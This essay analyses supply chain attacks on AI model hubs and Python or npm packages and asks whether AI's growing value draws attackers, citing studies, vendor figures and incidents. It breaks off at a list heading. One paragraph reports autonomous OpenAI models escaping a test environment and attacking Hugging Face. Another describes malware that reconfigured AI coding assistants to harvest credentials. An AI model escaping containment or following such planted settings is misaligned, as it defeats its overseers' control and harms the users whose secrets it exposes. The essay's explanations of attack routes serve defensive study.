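# Supply chain attacks on AI model hubs and machine-learning frameworks: will they grow as AI systems become more valuable?

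## How AI code and models are distributed, and where attackers can enter

A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or models they get from a source they trust. The attacker plants something malicious upstream, and the victims install it themselves. People who build AI systems run this risk because they write only a small part of what runs on their machines. They install code libraries from public package registries and download trained models and datasets from model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can upload them.

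The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the most important registry for AI because AI developers work mainly in the programming language Python. In a 2022 survey cited by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 88.3% of machine-learning practitioners named Python as their main language. PyPI's front page listed 843,286 projects in July 2026. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 736,344 packages with at least one release in March, up from 311,063 in 2021. It also found that "mcp", the abbreviation of a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, had become the third most common word in package names.

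Hugging Face is the main model hub, and so many models pass through it that it is an obvious place to attack. When Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, it said that more than 18 million people use the hub to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the purchase still needed clearance from regulators and the companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027. Officials at the US Department of Justice, who are concerned about competition, have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

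### Installing a library

Suppose a developer at a small company wants to adapt an open language model to sort customers' e-mails. She first runs a command to install a training library. The installer looks up the library's name on PyPI and downloads the newest version, then does the same for its dependencies (the other libraries it needs) and for their dependencies, so a request for one package may install dozens. Their code runs on her machine with her permissions, either during installation or when her program first loads the library, so it can read any file or password that she can.

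A developer installing a package relies first on its name. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, so an attacker can pick one that differs by a letter from a popular library's and wait for someone to mistype. PyPI (2025) now automatically flags suspected lookalikes when someone creates a project. A correctly typed name can also fetch the wrong package if the name exists in two indexes. In 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as a dependency that PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, kept in its own index, and the installer preferred the public copy.

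A project's maintainer, the person or group in charge of it, proves that role to the registry with an account or a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's real name, and everyone who updates receives the attacker's version. PyPI's review of 2025 describes a widespread phishing attack on its users and a campaign to extract tokens through GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. PyPI also checks for expired internet domains, because an attacker who buys the lapsed domain behind a maintainer's e-mail address can receive password-reset messages. A newer method, trusted publishing, lets projects release versions without keeping a long-lived token. It accounted for a little over 20% of the files uploaded that year, so most uploads still depended on a secret that someone could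 steal.

Many projects leave releases to a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, packages and publishes the code. Our developer then has to trust the pipeline too. An attacker who takes control of it can insert code after the final human review, so the source on GitHub may look clean while the package on PyPI is malicious. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes misconfigurations in the pipeline of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, that would have let an outsider take over build machines and produce malicious releases. Security researchers found those weaknesses, but in December 2024 attackers exploited the pipeline of Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software.

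The registry is also a trusted party, and it has few staff. PyPI handles over six billion requests a day, or about thirteen billion with file downloads (PyPI, 2026). One and a half full-time employees handle feature development, daily maintenance and a rising volume of security reports, and one more handles support requests. In the post, the director of engineering at the foundation that runs PyPI calls the gap between demand and staff a risk to Python packaging. The director adds that AI agents now install many packages on people's behalf, whereas the designers of registries assumed a person would decide to install something a few times a day. When an agent installs a package, our developer may never see its name.

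### Downloading a model

She downloads the model itself from Hugging Face as a folder of files. The folder contains the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and sometimes Python code. The uploader may be the company that trained the model, or a stranger who has adapted it, copied it, or given a malicious upload a name similar to a famous model's.

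Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documents active screening of uploads. It checks every file for known malware and accidentally included secrets, inspects the riskier model formats, and passes files to two outside security firms, Protect AI and JFrog. The other four rely on restricted file formats, isolated computing environments or the user's caution. PyTorch Hub stores no models centrally. It fetches a repository from GitHub and runs the repository's code to load the model.

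All of this assumes that the hub's owner still controls it. An attacker who broke into the hub might replace files under any uploader's name, so choosing a reputable source would no longer protect the developer. Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026. The Tribune's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.93 billion* (2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI models escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blamed engineering mistakes at his own company.

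### Opening the file

For years, developers saved many AI models with pickle, a Python format meant to store almost any object and rebuild it later. Rebuilding an object can require calling a function, so a pickle file consists of instructions that Python carries out in order, such as looking up a function by name and calling it with given values. Plain pickle does not restrict the lookup to harmless functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that starts another program as Python opens the file, before the developer has used the model. The rest of the file can hold a working model, which gives her no reason to suspect anything.

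Frameworks have tried to make pickle files safer to load. When PyTorch's "weights_only" setting is on, PyTorch still reads a pickle file, but with a restricted reader that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple types and imports no other code.

Hugging Face responded with a new format, safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a table giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software only copies the numbers into memory, because the file contains no instructions to run. This design removes the danger that pickle created in the weights file, so a scanner doesn't have to recognise the attack.

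But a working model needs code as well as weights, to define its layers and how they connect. Digregorio and colleagues say that formats that store only weights shift the trust problem, since the developer must get that code from somewhere. The same is true of safetensors. Usually she already has the code in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. But a model of a new design may need code that Transformers lacks, and its uploader can put the missing Python files in the folder beside the weights. Transformers runs them only if the developer agrees, normally by switching on a setting called "trust_remote_code". Once she does, the library downloads those files and runs them as ordinary Python, with the same access as any package she installs, and the safe format of the weights no longer protects her. Unless she also fixes the exact version, the library takes the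 latest one, which may differ from the code she inspected.

The software that loads models can also have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues examined two systems that are advertised as loading complete models safely: Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, and Skops, a tool for sharing models built with the library scikit-learn. Both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format that contains no code. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run code of their choosing through a crafted model file. In one, Keras looked up whatever the text named as a layer of the model without checking that it was a layer, so the text could name a function unrelated to machine learning. In another, Keras ignored its "safe_mode" setting without warning when it read files in an older format. Google's security team first declined to fix that flaw and said it would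 no longer treat the setting as a security boundary, but the Keras team repaired it later. The researchers reported the flaws to the maintainers, and their paper does not claim that criminals had used them. Their findings show that a text format does not guarantee safety when the program reading it can turn names into function calls.

Developers do not seem to take much care when they load models from hubs. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one open-source project. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories; other people had built 24 further models on it and used it in 82 public applications. In the recurring patterns of Python code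 that load such models, the researchers found no sign that anyone verified where a model came from, and some developers had switched protections off. A flag often means only that a file could carry malicious code, so the study measures exposure rather than attacks. Companies might also vet models outside the code that loads them. Still, the code itself would have done little to stop a malicious upload that reached these projects.

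### What an attacker may want

If one of these routes gets the attacker's code running on the developer's machine, the value of that access depends on the attacker's goal.

Credentials, such as passwords, access keys and tokens, are the most broadly useful thing to steal. Malware that collects them and sends them to the attacker, called a credential stealer, works the same way whatever the victim's job. The attacker can sell a key to a company's cloud account or use it to get further into the company's systems. A publishing token is worth more than its owner might think, because the attacker can use it to tamper with another package and reach all of that package's users.

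AI developers often have access to graphics processors, the expensive chips used to train and run models. An intruder can use these chips to mine cryptocurrency or run models at the victim's expense. Attackers can also get computing power by stealing credentials for a cloud account or a paid AI service.

An attacker may also want to steal the model itself, since whoever has the weights can run it without having paid to train it. This makes sense only if the model is worth running. Or the attacker may want to alter the model and leave it in place, which has an effect only if somebody depends on its answers. A backdoored model behaves normally except when a chosen trigger appears. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a system for recognising road signs mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign once it had a yellow square on it.

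Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, write that attackers are moving away from conventional goals such as access and data theft and towards manipulating what AI systems produce. Their evidence is thin, because the manipulations they describe come largely from academic experiments. The malicious PyTorch dependency of 2022 was a real attack, but it gathered data that an attacker could have wanted from any software developer: usernames, files from home directories, and environment variables, where developers often keep their keys.

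These three aims need to be considered separately because they differ in how strongly they suggest that AI attracted the attacker. Theft of credentials from an AI developer is weak evidence, because web developers have credentials too. Theft or alteration of weights is strong evidence, because the model itself is the target. Theft of computing power is in between, because cryptocurrency miners want any fast machine, but AI companies own an unusual number of them.

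### The question

Supply chain attacks on model hubs and machine-learning frameworks could become more frequent or more damaging without AI's rising value being the cause. Attacks on AI packages might increase because PyPI holds more than twice as many packages as it did in 2021, because software agents install packages without a person checking them, or because attackers have found that any developer's keys are worth stealing. In that case, attacks on AI packages would rise roughly in step with attacks on other packages, and attackers would mostly steal credentials. If AI's value is the cause, AI projects should make up a larger share of the targets than their share of use would explain, and attackers should be making a particular effort to get things that only AI developers have.

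## The case that more valuable AI systems will draw more attacks

People who expect AI's rising value to bring more attacks rely on a simple account of how attackers decide. An attack is worth making when

p × V > C + F

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the payoff, or what success is worth to this attacker. C is the cost of the attack, including the attackers' time, their tools and any access they buy. F is the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone catches and punishes them multiplied by how much the punishment would hurt. Attackers rarely calculate this exactly, and some attack for amusement or revenge, but a group that lives off its attacks can't keep making ones that lose money.

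A larger payoff can make a more expensive attack worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a criminal group can attack the users of an AI library in two ways. It can upload a package with a similar name, which costs $1,000, has a 5% chance of success and carries an expected penalty of $500. Or it can spend months breaking into the library's build pipeline, which costs $80,000, has a 40% chance of success and carries an expected penalty of $20,000. If success is worth $100,000 either way, the lookalike package gains the group $3,500 on average after costs and penalties, while the break-in loses it $60,000, so the group chooses the lookalike. If AI companies grow richer and success becomes worth $300,000, the average gain is $13,500 from the lookalike and $20,000 from the break-in, so the group switches to the break-in.

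If the argument is right, attackers should spend more on each attack as well as attacking more often. But other changes would produce the same pattern. If the cost of the break-in fell from $80,000 to $15,000, the group would switch even at the old payoff of $100,000. Better defences can also cancel out a higher payoff. If the library's maintainers cut the chance of a successful break-in to 20%, the group would lose money on average even with $300,000 at stake.

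### What AI companies own

Model weights are the clearest example of something valuable that only AI companies have. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

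Those two models are old now, and developers have since put far more into training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. It also argues that the techniques behind the models are worth stealing. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year, and a stolen technique can improve several generations of models. The paper gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power. A thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use a technique, whereas stolen weights can be used at once.

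AI developers also have more ordinary valuables, such as API keys, the secrets that customers use to reach paid AI services. LiteLLM, a library that attackers compromised in March 2026, connects applications to models from many providers. This role often gives it access to API keys, according to researchers at the security firm Sonatype quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. As companies connect their products to more AI services, a library like this handles more keys.

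A model's value to a thief may differ greatly from what it cost its owner. A criminal gang that stole a frontier model would need either the hardware to run it or a buyer willing to take the risk. The price a buyer would pay might also fall over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's model, this gives more people a reason to acquire the capability. But it should also reduce what a buyer will pay for a stolen model, because the buyer could wait and build or download something similar. So theft doesn't become more profitable in step with training costs, except perhaps for the newest models.

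### Why shared libraries and hubs multiply the payoff

An attacker's payoff from compromising a library is roughly the number of victims multiplied by what each is worth to the attacker. The $300,000 in the example could come from 300 companies worth $1,000 each to the attacker. Breaking into the build pipeline takes the same effort whether 300 companies install the library or 3,000 do, so attackers have good reason to choose software that many companies use.

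AI developers share many components. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in open-source projects and traced them into 185 software packages, 419 other models and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. A malicious change to a popular model could therefore reach people who have never heard of the model.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models carry significant supply-chain risks and that attackers are already exploiting them. This position paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the best-known statement of the problem. It gives examples of attacks at each stage of making and distributing a model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with one of its training runs. Attackers have also uploaded models under names that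 suggest a famous company made them. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, and some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one leaked token could do a lot of damage.

Users have little chance of noticing a swapped file. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of models on the hub are signed, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. They propose an easier method based on Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. The publisher proves her identity by logging in to an existing account, signs a digital fingerprint of the model with a temporary key, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it is the version she released. On a powerful machine, this took the researchers 1.4 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and about 32 minutes for one of 2.3 terabytes.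 A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, since a malicious publisher can sign too.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also address what they consider the most reasonable opposing view, that open models have more urgent problems and that protections would be premature or too expensive. They answer that signing is cheap and that hubs can introduce it before the underlying tools stabilize. This answers the cost objection persuasively, but it doesn't settle how urgent the threat is. Several of their examples, including the leaked tokens, come from researchers looking for weaknesses. They also attribute the high potential for attacks to how easy the attacks are and how few protections exist. In the payoff condition, those are reasons for a low C and a high p, and they don't depend on AI systems becoming more valuable.

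### Which attackers could afford more

A higher payoff matters most if it attracts attackers with more money and skill. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC, according to the people, time and money behind them. It pairs each class with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that an AI company would need to stop most attacks of that class. After consulting more than 30 experts, RAND also scored how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. It gave the same scores to two methods that concern this topic directly: deliberately compromising the machine-learning supply chain, and compromising other code that the target builds into its own.

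| Class of attack | Resources, up to | Chance of success with either method | What the matching security level adds for outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Up to 20% | Check the software's reputation before using it |
| OC2: skilled opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | Review suppliers' security |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | 60–80% | Keep an inventory of software and expect suppliers to match the company's own security |
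| OC4: ordinary operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Over 80% | Run only approved programs and require a recognised build-security standard for all software |
| OC5: top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | Use only software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The largest jump in the chance of success is between a lone professional and a crime syndicate, meaning a team of ten with $1 million to spend. If AI companies become valuable enough targets to attract such teams, supply chain attacks on them should succeed much more often.

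However, these percentages don't measure the chance of stealing a model. RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it moved the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft later failed. If a syndicate spent $1 million on a one in twenty chance of getting the weights, the weights would have to be worth more than $20 million to it to justify the attempt, even ignoring the penalty. RAND also asked the experts about attackers who were already trying to steal weights, so the percentages don't measure how many people want to.

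States don't need to sell what they steal, and they have often already paid for their tools and staff. RAND points out that this makes the marginal cost of another operation much lower than its full cost. Their hackers may also have legal cover at home, which reduces the expected penalty. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and in 2024 it judged that no AI company could reach SL5.

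States also have motives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that access to the best algorithms could partly make up for a country's worse hardware. Sabotage may be another aim. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns of hidden modifications that would make a model secretly serve somebody else's interests. It is hard to know how often states act on these motives through public libraries or hubs. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state operations they knew about had never become public. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that states aren't trying, but secret attacks can't be counted as support for the argument that more valuable AI systems will draw more attacks.

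The 2026 follow-up rates amateurs as more capable of supply chain attacks through software than RAND did in 2024, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The later experts were thinking about stealing techniques, which can leak from any researcher's laptop, rather than weights on guarded servers. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs the lowest score for these attacks. In the follow-up, which draws on a workshop in May 2025 and other contributions from 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them among the attacks that even amateurs can carry out, and call them "a near-universal threat surface". Their explanation is again that open-source software is easy to exploit. The experts were more worried about people, such as employees who talk too freely or former staff, than about software.

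### Who predicted growth, and when

Several researchers and organisations have made predictions of this kind, mostly in general terms. In 2024, RAND wrote that protecting frontier models would become more important as they grew more capable, and that if this happened quickly, companies would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that all the participants at an industry summit in September 2024 agreed that securing the supply chain of language models should be a priority. One participant described verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author as an open problem. The agreement on priorities doesn't imply that the participants expected attacks to increase.

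Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, described machine-learning systems as "increasingly vulnerable" because of their tangled open-source dependencies. That claim is about exposure, so it would hold even if AI had not become more valuable. The clearest argument that value attracts attacks came from RAND on 12 February 2026, when Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* that AI systems "become more attractive targets for misuse" as they become more capable and more embedded in important work.

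The attack on LiteLLM came less than six weeks later, but it is weak support for the statement as a prediction. "Misuse" covers far more than supply chain attacks, and the statement gives no rate or date, so any serious attack on an AI company would have fitted it equally well.

### The missing premise

Much of the argument rests on facts: training runs have grown, AI developers share libraries and a hub, and a compromised package can reach all of its users at once. The argument also relies on forecasts that AI companies will keep accumulating valuable things, which the trend so far supports, and that the payoff to thieves will rise faster than defences improve. The second forecast is more doubtful, because companies with more to lose can also spend more on security.

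The argument also depends on attackers responding to payoffs unique to AI, and none of these sources demonstrates that they do. If the attackers in the example took only passwords and cloud keys, 300 online shops might have suited them just as well, and the library's main attraction was its number of users. Sonatype's assessment of LiteLLM is consistent with both explanations. Its researchers thought the attackers wanted to exploit companies' rush to build AI applications, but they also saw signs of "a broad targeting strategy" aimed at developers and cloud systems in general. Attackers with that strategy would benefit from LiteLLM's popularity even if they had no use for an AI model.

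## The case that AI's value is not what drives the attacks

There are four independent reasons to doubt that AI's growing value will lead to more attacks. Attackers may compromise any popular library they can reach, whether or not AI developers use it. People who want a frontier model may have easier ways to get one than a supply chain attack. Reported attacks may be rising because more companies look for them. And defences may improve as fast as AI systems gain value.

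### A general wave of credential theft

In May 2026, malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI through TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) presents the incident as part of a shift towards attacking shared dependencies and developers' tools "rather than any single company". On this account, the attackers reached one of the world's most valuable AI companies the same way they reached everyone else who installed the library. OpenAI may prefer this account because being caught in a widespread attack looks less careless than being breached in a targeted one. Attackers could also target an industry without targeting a particular company in it.

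Better evidence comes from other attacks by people who seem to have had no interest in AI. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links four compromises on npm, the JavaScript registry, to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. The group's three big targets do everyday jobs: debug prints diagnostic messages, chalk colours text, and axios, which has over 100 million downloads a week, sends web requests. AWS thinks the group wanted money and found it far more efficient to compromise a few very popular packages than to attack organisations one at a time. Vanderlee and Carrera's *Batten Down Your Packages* (2026) reports that after the axios attack of March 2026, Google's security staff helped victims in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. An attack that spreads this widely will hit AI companies too, even if the attackers have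 no interest in AI.

The lures that attackers choose are also consistent with the view that AI's value is not what drives the attacks. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) attributes more than 800 malicious packages in 2025 to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Nearly 43% of them had names that referred to common developer tools, especially tools for building websites, such as Tailwind, Vite and React.

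EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports that Databricks, a data and AI company, examined what about 5,400 malicious packages tried to steal. The packages appeared on npm between December 2025 and October 2026. Each month, only 1% to 4% of them sought AI developers' credentials, whereas 22% sought npm publishing tokens in March. If thieves were turning to AI, the AI share should have risen, and it apparently didn't. But npm is a poor place to look for such a change, because AI developers work mainly in Python. The percentages are also based on the number of packages, so one that nobody installed counts as much as one with millions of users.

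Most figures for the size of the general wave of attacks come from companies that sell protection against it. Sonatype sells a product that blocks malicious packages, ReversingLabs (2026) sells software analysis, and JFrog sells scanning. BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks* summarises JFrog's annual report. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* and Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* also come from security vendors. Vanderlee and Carrera work for Google, which sells security services too, but they cite data from the non-profit Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

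| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderlee and Carrera, citing OpenSSF | Malicious open-source packages | Up 1,444% from 2024 to 2025 |
| BriefGlance, on JFrog | Malicious npm packages | Up 451% in a year, with 177,000 new ones |
| ReversingLabs | Detections of malicious packages | Up 73% in 2025 |
| Sonatype | New malicious packages on four registries and Hugging Face | 454,648 in 2025 |
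| Phoenix Security | Attack campaigns | 8 from June to December 2024, 14 in 2025, 37 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rubrik Zero Labs | Supply chain incidents | More than 400 from January to July 2026 |

All the growth figures show increases, but one is 73% and another is 1,444%, so they can't be measuring the same thing. The sources agree more on where the malware is. ReversingLabs found nearly 90% of the malware it detected in 2025 on npm, and Sonatype found over 99% there. Rubrik counts incidents instead of packages, and of those where it knew the registry, 50.2% were on npm and 7.1% on PyPI. If AI were the main reason for the attacks, they would probably be concentrated on PyPI.

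Some attackers do target AI developers, however. In February 2026 the security firm Socket found a self-spreading credential stealer in at least 19 npm packages, three of which had names resembling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the malware collected API keys for nine AI model providers. It also tampered with the settings of several AI coding assistants to make them gather passwords and keys for the attacker. But the malware took cryptocurrency keys and ordinary cloud credentials as well, so AI credentials were only some of what its makers wanted.

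Attackers do specialise when an industry holds something they want, as they have with cryptocurrency. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how a North Korean group compromised one developer's machine to steal about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from a single organisation. That took more planning than compromising a popular library. If stolen AI assets became as easy to sell, groups like this would have a similar reason to plan thefts of them.

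An attacker who is indifferent to AI still infects more AI companies as they become a larger share of a software library's users. Suppose a campaign infects 1,000 companies a year regardless of industry, and 20 of them build AI systems. If AI companies grow to a tenth of the library's users, the same campaign infects 100 of them. If their stolen keys also sell for more than other companies' keys, each campaign earns more, so more campaigns become worth running. AI's value would then be driving attacks even though no attacker had picked a library because of AI. The share of AI packages among the targets might stay flat, so a flat share can't rule out this indirect effect. The general wave of supply chain attacks explains well how attackers choose their targets, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to their income.

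### Easier ways to get a frontier model

Planting malware in a library is a poor way to steal a particular company's model. The malware lands on whichever machines install the library, so the thief has to hope that one of them belongs to someone at the right company, and must still get from that machine to the guarded servers that hold the weights. It may be simpler to recruit an employee who already has access, trick one into revealing a password, or buy a stolen account.

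A thief who wants only a model's abilities may not need to break in and steal its weights. He can send the model large numbers of questions through an ordinary paid account and train his own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy is usually worse than the original, and he has to pay for the queries and the training.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for RAND lean towards this view, since they worried more about people than about software. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training run. He already had access, so he didn't need a malicious package.

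As model weights become more valuable, thieves could even turn away from attacks through libraries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a library attack costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of yielding the weights, while recruiting an insider costs $2 million, including the expected penalty, and has a 10% chance. If the weights are worth $15 million to the thief, the library attack gains $50,000 on average and recruiting an insider loses $500,000. If they are worth $100 million, the library attack gains $900,000 on average and recruiting an insider gains $8 million. As the weights' value rises, the chance of success matters more relative to the cost, so the thief moves to the most reliable route, which in this example is recruiting an insider.

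The leading states, though, could use the resources that RAND attributes to them to both recruit an insider and compromise a library. Querying a model also doesn't help a saboteur, who has to change the original.

The routes also overlap. In the axios attack, the North Koreans deceived a maintainer, then used the maintainer's account to publish malware. TeamPCP, the group behind the attack on LiteLLM, stole credentials through compromised packages between February and May 2026, then sold them or worked with extortion gangs, according to Vanderlee and Carrera. Someone who buys a stolen account to get into an AI company may therefore be using credentials stolen in a supply chain attack.

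The argument is a strong one against the forecast that attacks on public libraries will come mainly from people who want frontier weights, but it doesn't apply to thieves who want API keys or computing power.

### Reports that grow faster than attacks

The number of reported attacks depends on how many occur and how many are detected. If attackers upload 1,000 malicious files every year and scanners improve from finding 20% of them to finding 60%, the reported number triples while the danger stays the same. A company that sells scanning benefits from this result because it makes the threat look as if it is growing and shows that the product works.

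Counts of malicious models on hubs can include researchers' own tests. A researcher testing a hub's defences may upload a model containing harmless code that behaves like an attack, and a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions will flag the file whatever the uploader intended. JFrog detected 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 6,000 models there. This total doesn't separate attacks from tests. If many of the 495 are tests, the total is weaker evidence than it appears that criminals have started using model hubs.

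Sonatype's breakdown shows a similar weakness in the package counts. Of the malicious packages it logged in 2025, 55.9% were what it calls repository abuse, such as packages published to gain advertising clicks or reward tokens. Another 27.5% were merely unwanted, including some that were empty. Only 3.9%, or about 17,700, stole secrets.

A single flood of packages can make up a large share of a year's count. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes people who filled npm with automatically generated packages to earn cryptocurrency rewards. A flood of that size equals a third of the packages Sonatype added to its count in 2025. Sonatype's count also grew unevenly, from 877,522 in *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025) to 1,233,219 by the end of the year, which implies that over three-quarters of the year's packages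 came in the last three months.

Packages that steal secrets, which most resemble the attacks on AI developers, were no more numerous in early 2026 than in 2025. Sonatype (2026) reported about 4,200 in the first quarter, compared with an average of about 4,400 a quarter in 2025 (17,700 over the year), although it had announced in January that open-source malware had grown by 75%. Databricks reached a similar conclusion. Its monthly counts varied fifteenfold, but when it treated each campaign as a single actor, the rate relative to all packages published was steady.

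Sonatype's quarterly figures call for some caution. It identified 21,764 packages in the first quarter of 2026, yet its running total rose by about 114,000. The newer total goes back to 2017 and the older one to 2019, which may explain part of the gap. The same announcement also advertises Sonatype's firewall, which it says prevented 136,107 attacks in the quarter. Sonatype's next instalment, the *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026), appeared as a sponsored feature, but it acknowledges that quantity alone is not a proper measure of risk.

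But removing the junk packages would barely reduce the danger. Databricks found that hijacked versions of legitimate packages were 7% of the malicious packages it studied but accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. It also found three waves of hijackings in May, June and August 2026, two of which affected more than 100 packages each. Phoenix Security's list is much narrower and harder to inflate with spam, and it grew from 14 campaigns in all of 2025 to 37 in half a year. Phoenix is also a vendor with a commercial interest in reporting attacks, and it may have begun to collect more thoroughly. OpenAI did not have that commercial interest when it admitted that malware had reached its employees.

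The lull in secret-stealing packages may also have been short. In the second quarter of 2026, Sonatype counted 2,155 secret-stealing packages on PyPI and 1,962 on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Their combined total nearly matched the first quarter's total for all registries.

The headline totals are therefore nearly useless for judging whether AI's value attracts attackers. The number of separate campaigns and the number of people who downloaded hijacked packages are better measures, and they give a more worrying picture of 2026 than the first-quarter count of secret-stealing packages.

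### Defences that improve after each attack

OpenAI's account of the TanStack incident describes something close to a test of settings that make a computer refuse packages published too recently. The company sped up the roll-out of these and other security controls after the axios attack in March, but it was still under way in May, and the two infected devices hadn't yet received the settings. OpenAI says the settings would have blocked the malicious package. Waiting works because other people usually find the malware first. For example, npm removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours.

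Registries have also learned from attacks. ReversingLabs found that while malware on npm more than doubled in 2025, detections fell by 43% on PyPI and by 60% on NuGet. It credits controls such as mandatory two-factor authentication and trusted publishing, which it says npm was slower to adopt. Vanderlee and Carrera list further changes from July 2026. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, so a thief with a stolen token can't add malware to an old version that people already trust. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing a new version. npm has stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which should stop many attacks of the familiar kind, since Databricks found new or altered scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions it studied.

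If each attack leads to a repair like these, the number of successful thefts need not rise as AI systems become more valuable. AI companies that grow richer can also pay for better protection, as OpenAI did.

The most common objection is that attackers move to other platforms, so a fall in attacks on PyPI may only mean a rise elsewhere. ReversingLabs itself says that stronger controls are driving attackers to platforms with fewer controls, and Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026) names smaller repositories and developer-tool marketplaces among the new targets.

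The fall on PyPI didn't last either. Less than 1% of the malware Sonatype found in all of 2025 was outside npm, which is fewer than 4,600 packages. In the first quarter of 2026, it found about 3,900 on PyPI alone. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) found that malware on npm and PyPI grew at similar rates between January and May.

New defences can have weaknesses too. Whoever controls a project's build pipeline can still release malware through trusted publishing. Databricks reports that in June 2026 attackers republished every package belonging to one vendor this way in a single day. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article that features the firm Bloom Security, reports a flaw in npm's version of the system. Waiting periods help only if somebody spots the malware before the wait is over.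 AWS reports that some attackers now publish useful software for weeks or months before they turn it against its users.

Vanderlee and Carrera, who describe the new protections in detail, still expect attacks on open-source software to grow through the rest of 2026 and beyond. The record so far supports a modest version of the argument, that particular defences stop particular attacks, sometimes very well. A drop on one registry in one year isn't evidence that defenders are ahead overall.

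### The points in dispute

The two sides agree on most of the incidents. They disagree about six questions of fact:

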